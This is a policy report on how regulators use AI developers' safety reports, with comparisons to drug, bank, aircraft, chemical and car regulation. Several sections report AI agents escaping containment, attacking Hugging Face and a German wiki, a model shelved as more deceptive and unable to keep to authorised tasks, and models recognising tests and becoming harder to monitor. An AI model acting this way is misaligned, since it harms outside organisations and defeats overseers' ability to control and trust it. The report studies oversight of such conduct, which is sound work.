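The Star's report, from the news agency AFP, connects the Office's requests to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that summer. Those attacks probably influenced the security questions, but the Office had gained its powers only three weeks earlier and would very likely have sent some requests around that time anyway. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

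Virkkunen also said the request did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. Her remark may be the best public evidence that the Office uses what developers tell it. Earlier conversations, and perhaps Model Reports, may have answered enough of the Office's questions that it didn't need to ask again. It is also possible that the Office went easier on companies it already knew well.

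A company that ignores one of these requests can expect a second, and the Commission can fine it if it ignores that too. According to Mätzler, the Office has also launched other ways to get information: a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a channel for businesses that build products on a developer's model.

### What followed by December

On 7 September, the Commission said it was looking into the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring. A report on the case had appeared the previous Friday, according to The Brussels Times. It is unclear what OpenAI had reported about the wiki by then, so it's impossible to say whether OpenAI or outside researchers prompted the Commission to act.

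In October, the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had attacked outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. The Office had read these documents closely enough to notice that something was missing, and it used a legal power to get more. That meets most of the definition of "use", although the documents concerned incidents and probably contained few routine test results.

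The Office's scientific panel held a special meeting the same day. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it discussed loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. The panel has since contributed questions to the Office's requests to companies about what their reports left out. Its members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped design those reports by helping to write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

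The European Commission asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether any of these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices as a result (*AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November). Asking for every instance was sensible, because outsiders had already found two cases at OpenAI that the company had been slow to disclose.

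According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question comes closer than the others to a decision based on test results, because the trend shows up in tests. The Office could have learned of the trend from developers, since the Code requires them to state in their Model Reports if a model's written reasoning has become harder to follow. It could equally have read about it in published research.

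By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may argue that the attacks show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts doubt this argument will succeed, because the Act has an exemption for research. If the Commission tries it, it would need to compare what each company predicted with what its models did. The safety frameworks and Model Reports that the companies submitted would be important evidence, and this could become the first public case in which such a report affected an enforcement decision.

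The process has been slow compared with AI development. Four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the Bloomberg report. In that time OpenAI planned one new model, shelved it and released another. Three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, urging the Commission to use all its powers, from testing models to taking them off the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to get better at verifying those declarations.

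#### Have the compliance dialogues changed anything?

In its description of the technical compliance dialogues, the European Commission gives no example of a model or safeguard that changed because of them.

Reported results may well have led to some changes through the Office's talks with companies. For example, an official might have told a company that its biology tests were too easy, and the company might have replaced them before its next release. The company would have little reason to announce this, since it would be admitting that the old tests were inadequate, and the Office couldn't easily announce it without revealing confidential information. The public evidence would therefore look much the same whether these talks were the most effective part of the EU's system or had achieved almost nothing.

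### Did tests of Mythos Preview lead to an executive order?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's own tests had indicated that the model could find exploitable software bugs at scale, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Blockport also reported that the White House was considering a plan to require government review of the most powerful models before wide release. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary.

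The order's timing and design suggest that Mythos Preview influenced it. The review covers only hacking, the ability that had worried Anthropic. It also allows trusted partners to use a new model to strengthen their defences before the public gets it, much as Project Glasswing did. If the White House had wanted more oversight of AI in general, it would probably have included biological weapons too.

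Still, none of this proves that the test results caused the order. Mythos Preview was not the only model to raise concerns that spring. A safety evaluation had found that an advanced OpenAI model could reverse-engineer software, or work out how a program functions from the finished product. Officials may also have reacted more to the publicity around Project Glasswing than to any test score.

It was hard at the time to know how worried to be. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. An official who had seen only the headlines could easily have missed this distinction.

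It is also unclear which federal agency saw the results first. CAISI is the most likely candidate, because its 2024 agreement with Anthropic gave it access to major new models before release. If CAISI tested Mythos Preview itself, the order was partly a response to the government's own testing as well as to Anthropic's disclosure. The order gave the National Security Agency the leading role, but that doesn't show which agency first raised concerns.

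The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic that month are harder to explain. Anthropic said on 12 June that the department had ordered it to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "national security" reasons, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The company had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. If a test result prompted the order, officials probably knew about it before the launch, because three days leave little time for new tests. But the trigger could also have been something users discovered after the launch, or a political decision that had little to do with testing.

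The order also affected Europeans. The Commission said it was assessing the consequences for users in the EU, and that measures against the risks of advanced models should not discriminate against partners. Without knowing what the Americans had found, European officials could hardly judge whether the restriction was justified.

The EU also responded to the new hacking abilities. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Commission produced an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen justified the plan by the speed and low cost of AI-written attacks. She said a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while advanced AI can produce a way to exploit one in minutes or hours. Supporters of reporting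 hope for roughly this kind of response, in which news of a dangerous ability reaches officials who can prepare for it. But the news reached the EU before its reporting rules were enforceable, and Anthropic had announced it publicly.

### What prompted California's new plans

Newsom issued his order to state agencies on 18 September in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist. The order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047. It convened outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

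The California Government Operations Agency published its report on 18 November. As the Governor of California summarised them, the main recommendations are that:

- the state, and not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
- companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident;
- companies should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
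- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

These are still recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation. The governor's office justified them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, as well as growing concern about companies using AI to build new AI models. It did not attribute any of this to information companies filed under SB 53.

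Some of that information may have had an indirect influence, because the agency consulted Cal OES. Even if Cal OES staff could not share the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, someone who had read them could still have told the agency in general terms that the state needed better information.

The recommendation to expand incident reporting also reflects a gap in the information California received. Cal OES had concluded that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so the law's most visible effect on policy so far may have been to reveal its narrow scope.

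There is only weak evidence that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, or Anthropic's statement that it had met its own threshold, led the agency to recommend a cap on recursive self-improvement. Both came out in the two weeks before the state's report, but the agency had presumably drafted most of the report by then, and people had worried about recursive self-improvement for years.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

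California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the state's lawyers used anything OpenAI had filed under SB 53. They may not have needed to, because OpenAI and METR had both published detailed accounts of the attack. There may also have been no incident report to cite, given how Cal OES read the law.

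The confidential summaries could matter more, because the case depends partly on what OpenAI should have foreseen. If OpenAI reported in one of them, before July, that agents in training sometimes reached the internet without permission, that would help show that the company knew of the danger. If it left this out, the state could question whether OpenAI had disclosed enough. The lawsuit may also give the state a chance to obtain internal test records that Cal OES has no power to demand.

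### Where government tests led to fixes

Government testing has the clearest record of changing what developers do. In the best examples, OpenAI made fixes to its biological safeguards after AISI's reports and to ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's tests. Both times, the government gave the company specific findings it could act on, and the company later acknowledged this.

These cases also didn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous the model was. An engineer who sees an attack get past a safeguard can start fixing the safeguard immediately. If AISI had told OpenAI that its threshold for biological risk was too high, the two might have argued for months. This kind of testing is very good for repairing particular safeguards, but it can leave bigger questions about a model unanswered.

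The evidence is weaker for AISI's test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, so Anthropic may have learned from the incident. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or just better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic could also have been working on the problem before AISI found it.

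It's even harder to find a British policy that changed because of an AISI result. The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, after a summer of alarming incidents, including AISI's own. Ministers may have been persuaded by AISI's findings, by the news from OpenAI, or by a sense that AI was moving quickly. AISI's directors had also written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham by the end of November, so its findings can reach the top of government. But without a law on frontier models, even a minister convinced by a bad result could do little more than ask the developer to respond.

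### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

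OpenAI ran tests, compared the results with a standard, and didn't release the model. That is the most direct effect of a test result in any of these cases. The people who made the decision could see the transcripts, question the testers and order more tests. No government can do all of these things before a model is released.

OpenAI may have had outside pressure in mind, because it was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento were watching closely. A company is more likely to stick to its standards when it expects someone to ask about them later. But a developer can change its standards or decide that a result is acceptable, and the public would probably never hear about a model that narrowly passed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

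Anthropic made similar choices when it restricted Mythos Preview and decided not to release the internal model it calls Model 2. With both companies, the public learned about a bad result because the developer had already acted on it. A regulator would mostly be useful when a developer sees a bad result and wants to go ahead anyway.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Officials may still be reading the reports, since the public would not see most good uses of a confidential report. For example, an official might read that a developer had given its model only one attempt at each hacking task, and ask the developer to repeat the test with a hundred. If the score went up and the company added a safeguard, the public would see the safeguard but not the official's request.

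Officials also can't cite confidential evidence when they explain a decision. A governor who had read an alarming confidential summary and an alarming newspaper article on the same day could mention only the article. As a result, public information may appear to have influenced decisions more than it did.

The lack of public examples is some evidence that reports rarely lead to visible action, but very little evidence that nobody reads them. Suppose the AI Office receives 40 Model Reports a year and reads all of them carefully, and each has a 2% chance of leading to a decision that the public can connect to it. The chance of seeing no such decision in a year would still be about 45% (0.98^40). If each report had a 10% chance, that figure would fall to about 1.5%.

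The rules are also new, and officials may need several reports from the same company before they notice that something has changed.

The table lists the main decisions, including those that developers made after a government or internal test.

| Decision | Date | What prompted it | How clear is the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fixes weaknesses in its biological safeguards and in ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | Government tests by AISI and CAISI | Clear |
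| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Probably Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview, perhaps with government tests | Likely, but not proven |
| US order to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | 2026 | The hacking abilities of advanced models | Clear in general, but not tied to one test |
| EU's first formal requests: copyright | August 2026 | Missing documents and unanswered informal questions | Clear |
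| EU's first formal requests: safety | August 2026 | New legal powers, and probably the July attacks | Fairly clear |
| EU inquiry into the German wiki | September 2026 | Outside researchers, an incident report from OpenAI, or both | Unclear |
| California governor's order | 18 September 2026 | Publicly known incidents | Clear |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | The company's own tests | Clear |
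| EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents | October 2026 | The July attacks, and gaps in documents the companies had volunteered | Clear |
| Extra £120 million for AISI | October 2026 | Unknown | Unclear |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Clear, but any use of SB 53 filings is unknown |
| California's recommendations for stricter rules | 18 November 2026 | Publicly known incidents, and concern about AI that builds AI | Clear, but any influence from SB 53 filings is unknown |

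## How do regulators in other industries use company safety data?

The AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to know whether officials will use what they receive. Regulators of drugs, banks, aircraft, chemicals and cars have relied on company data for decades, and auditors have closely examined several of these regulators.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Reserve make the fullest use of company data. Both receive detailed data, analyse it themselves and must then make a decision. The US aviation regulator also had to decide whether to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but it left much of the analysis to Boeing. The EU's chemicals agency and the US road safety agency received far more filings than their staff could examine properly.

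### Drugs: the FDA redoes the company's analysis

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the FDA that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The application includes data on each patient in the company's trials, such as which treatment they took, what side effects they had and, if they dropped out, why. A team of FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists reviews the application.

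The team doesn't have to accept the company's calculations. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, part of an archived FDA handbook, if a doctor disagrees with the company about which patients to count, the doctor can recheck the drug's effect using a different group. If the answer changes, the doctor can ask a statistician to redo the analysis. The FDA's *Office of Biostatistics* describes an office of statisticians whose research ranges from trial design to ways of telling cause from coincidence.

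Reviewers also look for errors in the data itself. According to an older account from the National Academies, reviewers help inspectors choose which trial sites to visit, and check deaths and other serious events patient by patient. These audits often took at least half the time doctors and statisticians spent on a review.

A 1980 trial shows why examining company data is worth the effort. The researchers reported that sulfinpyrazone, an old gout drug, had cut sudden deaths by about three-quarters in the first months after a heart attack. They had left 71 patients out of the main analysis because these patients turned out not to meet the trial's entry rules, but the FDA could see what had happened to them.

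| | Deaths on sulfinpyrazone | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) |
| Patients left out | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) |
| Everyone | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) |

Leaving these patients out had increased the drug's apparent advantage from 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points. FDA reviewers also went through the individual deaths and found that the researchers had classified the causes unreliably, which the reviewers could not have discovered from a table of results. This undermined a claim about sudden death in particular. The FDA refused to approve the drug for this use.

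This kind of review needs many people. The FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff before layoffs in 2025. Companies pay for much of the work through fees, which exceed $4 million for an application with new clinical data. In the decade after Congress introduced the fees in 1992, they paid for about 700 extra people to work on drug reviews. In return, the FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. The fees pay for expertise the agency could not otherwise afford, but its reviewers have worked under constant pressure to meet the deadlines.

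Of 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between October 2000 and September 2012, the agency approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually. The FDA Group, a consultancy, examined 89 refusal letters from January 2024 to January 2025. The agency cited problems with factory inspections in more than half of them, and weak clinical evidence or statistics in about a third. The FDA therefore relies heavily on visiting companies as well as on analysing their data.

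Good data and skilled reviewers still don't guarantee a good decision. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm even though one of its own statisticians and a panel of outside advisers had found the evidence unconvincing. FDA reviewers made an extensive effort to counter the panel's criticisms after it met, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. The FDA released the review documents, so outsiders could at least follow the argument. Craven (2025), in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data*, reports on a proposal by some researchers that regulators also publish their own analyses in academic outlets, next to the company's results.

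### Banks: the Federal Reserve runs its own models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a stress test every year to estimate whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

Banks submit the data on a set of forms called FR Y-14, which the Fed has proposed updating to capture risks better (RegAlert, 2025). For mortgages and credit cards, banks report details of individual loans, including the balance, the borrower's credit score and any missed payments.

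The Fed then designs a hypothetical recession. The 2026 test covers 32 banks and assumes that unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Fed economists use their own models to estimate each bank's losses, so a bank can't improve its result by using a more optimistic model.

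The result feeds into a rule about capital, which is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. For a simple example, take a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets:

1. The bank starts with capital of 12%, and the Fed's models show it falling to 9% in the recession. That is a drop of 3 points.
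2. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points. The bank's "stress capital buffer" is therefore 3.5%. The minimum is 2.5%, however well the bank does.
3. The buffer comes on top of a basic requirement of 4.5%, so the bank needs 8%, or $40 billion. The very largest banks need more.

If the Fed's models had projected losses one percentage point higher, this bank would need another $5 billion in capital. A bank that falls below its total capital requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

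Bank stress tests have had large effects since the first one in 2009, when the Fed and other regulators examined 19 banks and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

But the Fed's models depend on data from the banks. In 2014, Bank of America itself found that it had overstated its capital by about $4 billion, after the Fed had already approved its plans to pay more to shareholders. The Fed made the bank suspend those payments and submit a new plan.

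The Fed can also test for the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had grown so quickly that the stress test did not yet cover it, and the test might not have helped, because the scenarios at the time assumed low or falling rates. The Fed's supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed. The Fed's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

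Banks complain that the models are too secret and that their requirements rise and fall unpredictably. Some of this movement comes from the scenario rather than the bank. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) explained that interest rates fell less in that year's scenario than in the previous one, which reduced the gains some banks would make on their bonds.

Banking groups sued in December 2024. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed opening the models to public comment, and SIFMA (2026) and other industry associations responded in detail. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the delay would let the Board "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models".

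Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, opposed the proposal. He worried that it would weaken the test, partly because banks that know the models in detail can arrange their business to do well on it. Publishing the models lets outside experts find mistakes in them, but it may also help banks pass the test without becoming safer.

### Aircraft: what the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. The maker submits plans for how it will show this, then safety analyses and flight test results. For decades, the FAA has let some company employees approve parts of this work on its behalf.

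The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, had new flight-control software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Two investigations examined what the FAA had known. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The House report is harsher in tone, but the two reports agree on most of the important facts about what information reached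 the FAA.

| What Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, because no rule required Boeing to share it |
| MCAS was new to commercial aircraft | Some documents that called it new, and others that presented it as an addition to an existing system |
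| In March 2016, Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and raised the furthest it could move the stabiliser at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Some briefings and flight tests of the new version, but some of the approval documents still described the old one |
| A detailed analysis of what could go wrong, including the assumptions behind it | A summary, too late for the FAA to influence the design |

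These facts would have been more worrying together than separately. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved just over 1 degree. The redesigned software could move it the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, less time than Boeing's own test pilot had needed to react. An FAA engineer with all of these numbers could have quickly made this comparison.

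Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly named the software to the FAA and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS". But the information was spread over many documents and went to separate groups within the agency. Boeing had a reason not to make it easier to find. In 2013 its employees discussed how emphasising that MCAS was new could have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

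On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilot manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA also had few people to work out how the information fit together. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that handled approvals on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45. Only 24 of these were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept two important safety analyses covering MCAS for its own review, but delegated those to Boeing too in the months before approval.

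The technical reviewers thought delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. In their view, FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate paper on it, and that paper would probably have revealed the danger. The FAA wrote 88 such papers on the MAX, but none was about MCAS.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not give these employees enough independence. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open.

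The FAA did its own analysis after the first crash and estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months later.

### Chemicals: a third of the checked files fell short

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier describes the substance, its uses, its hazards and how to handle it safely. Larger quantities require more safety tests.

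ECHA gets most of its evidence from study summaries that companies write. Its scientists can judge whether a company did the right studies and described them properly, but unlike the FDA's reviewers, they usually can't recalculate the results from raw data.

When a company registers a substance, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but doesn't approve the substance. The company can then sell it. A thorough review of the quality of the evidence comes later, if at all.

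The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band. By 2019 companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers, and about a third of those ECHA had checked did not meet the requirements, according to the European Commission (2019). The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) announced a plan to "scrutinise all REACH registrations by 2027", though most would get less than a full check. The EU then raised the legal minimum to 20%, to be met by 2023 for substances in quantities of 100 tonnes or more and by 2027 for the rest.

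JD Supra reports that ECHA picks out dossiers that look likely to have gaps, so the share of deficient dossiers among all dossiers could be lower than a third. But a study by German authorities suggested that deficiencies were widespread.

ECHA has since checked many more dossiers, reaching 16,100, or 23.5% of the total, by the end of 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. That percentage implies a total of about 68,500, which evidently excludes some of the 90,000 dossiers that the Commission counted.

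In 2025, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) covered nearly 1,200 dossiers with 214 checks. One check can cover several dossiers because companies that sell the same substance usually register together and share the evidence. ECHA inspected 13 dossiers from a few companies that had left such a group to file on their own, and found almost all of them deficient.

At the 2025 rate, ECHA would need more than 40 years to check the remaining dossiers. The backlog is less serious than it sounds because the agency starts with the substances that worry it most. But a company with a weak dossier on an obscure substance can expect a long wait before anyone examines the dossier closely.

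When ECHA finds a gap, it can order the company to supply the missing evidence. In the year it passed the 20% mark, it issued 251 decisions asking companies for more data on long-term effects on health or the environment. Some of the studies needed take years, and the substance can usually stay on sale in the meantime. If a company doesn't comply, ECHA must rely on national authorities to enforce the decision.

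The checks therefore help improve the data, which authorities can later use to restrict a dangerous substance, but they are much less useful for stopping one from reaching the market.

### Cars: warnings that nobody connected

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal standards, without needing government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards. Every quarter, carmakers send NHTSA "early warning" reports with claims of deaths and injuries, technical reports from the field, and counts of complaints and warranty claims. NHTSA can open an investigation and order a recall.

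In some small cars made by General Motors (GM), the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first encountered the problem. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had received relevant reports for years. In a 2015 audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, the Transportation Department's inspector general described several reasons why it had not used them:

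- In 2007 GM sent NHTSA a state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not opened. NHTSA staff reviewed the report but overlooked this.
- Carmakers sorted their counts into 24 broad categories, although a car can have more than 15,000 parts. Reports about one faulty switch could end up under the engine, the electrical system or the airbags.
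- NHTSA did not verify that companies' reports were complete and accurate.
- The staff who interpreted the statistical results told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.
- One person did the first screening of complaints from the public, and nearly 78,000 of these arrived in 2014.

NHTSA staff had noticed a possible airbag problem in these cars and proposed an investigation in 2007, but the agency decided against it. GM shared much of the blame, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over its failure to disclose the defect. The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and NHTSA accepted all of them.

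Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report individual crashes involving automated vehicles, so its staff no longer have to find one bad crash in a table of totals. The original order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days. NHTSA later relaxed the first deadline to five days. Staff still depend on the company to describe each crash honestly.

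Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, gave NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, incomplete reports of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written report described the collision but left out the dragging, and so did the ten-day update, although people at the company knew about it by then. The omission mattered because a careful human driver could have had the same collision, but the dragging showed that the car had not detected a person underneath it.

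California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

### When do regulators use the data?

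| Regulator | What its staff could analyse | Amount to review | What happened if the evidence was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Data on individual patients | About 50 new drugs approved in a typical year | The company could not sell the drug |
| Federal Reserve | Data on individual loans | 32 banks in 2026 | The bank could need more capital |
| FAA, on the 737 MAX | Summaries and scattered documents | 91 certification plans for one aircraft | The FAA could withhold approval, but Boeing judged much of the evidence |
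| ECHA | Mostly summaries of studies | More than 90,000 dossiers | ECHA could ask for more tests while sales continued |
| NHTSA, on GM's switches | Counts, claims and field reports | Nearly 78,000 public complaints in 2014, plus companies' reports | Nothing, unless staff noticed a pattern |

The FDA has to answer every application and the Federal Reserve has to give every bank a number, so neither can simply file what it receives. At NHTSA, nobody was waiting for a reply, which made it much easier to miss a warning. Doing nothing was the default, and a busy employee did not have to justify it.

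Companies' incentives also depend on who loses when evidence is missing. A drug company with a gap in its data can't sell its drug, so it has a strong reason to fill the gap. A chemical company may prefer to wait, because a new study costs money and could reveal a hazard. GM could keep selling cars for as long as NHTSA failed to connect the reports.

A regulator with detailed data can reach a different conclusion from the company's. The FDA could count the excluded heart patients because it had their records. ECHA's staff would often have to ask for the study first. The FAA had plenty of documents on the 737 MAX, but the summary of hazards it received left out the underlying assumptions, and the number of documents made MCAS harder to understand.

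The regulators that used their data best had staff with the right skills and a manageable number of cases. At the FDA, companies help pay for those staff. NHTSA lacked the statisticians and the time, and the FAA had engineers but far too few for Boeing's programmes. Regulators also benefit from information that the company doesn't control. The FDA inspects factories and trial sites, and California's vehicle regulator says it learned from another agency what Cruise had left out.

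Five industries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, particularly since the FDA and the Federal Reserve meet nearly all of them. Comparing the FDA with the FAA is still suggestive. Both had the legal power to refuse approval, but the FDA did its own analysis, while the FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of it. This power was little use to the FAA when nobody at the agency understood the reasons to refuse.

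### Where the comparison with AI fails

In these industries, regulators and companies mostly agree on how to measure what they care about. The FDA and a drug company can settle before a trial what it will measure and how many patients it needs. AI testers don't have methods this stable. For example, an update to one virology test reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. If an AI agency reran a company's test and got a different answer, the two could argue for months about whose method was better.

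A regulator can use a method that companies dispute. The Fed chooses its own models and applies them to every bank it tests, and banks must accept the results even when they object. But the Fed can compare its predictions with what happens to banks in a real recession. Aviation regulators also have a long record to learn from. In the five years before the 737 MAX review, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Nobody has a similar record for the catastrophes that AI laws are meant to prevent, so a regulator can't easily find out whether a test predicts them.

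AI models also change much faster. A drug remains the same molecule throughout a ten-month review, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time and change the safeguards on the old ones more than once. Paperwork can easily become outdated even in a slow industry like aviation. Boeing changed one piece of software on the 737 MAX a year before the plane was approved, and some of the paperwork was never updated.

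AI models also differ from chemicals in that some can detect when they are being tested. The closest parallel is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves better in tests.

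Most AI reporting laws also lack the approval decision that the FDA's system depends on. Developers don't need approval from the EU's AI Office or Cal OES, so a model can stay on the market even if no official reads its file. REACH is a much closer comparison than drug approval, because under REACH a company submits its evidence, starts selling, and may or may not hear from the regulator later. The EU has stronger powers over AI models than ECHA has over registered chemicals, including the power to order a recall, but its officials have to decide to use them.

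AI agencies compare better on workload and staffing. Perhaps ten developers send the EU's AI Office full reports, which is closer to the Fed's 32 banks than to ECHA's tens of thousands of dossiers. The Office's safety unit has about four people for each of those developers, while the FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

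## What would make the reports more useful?

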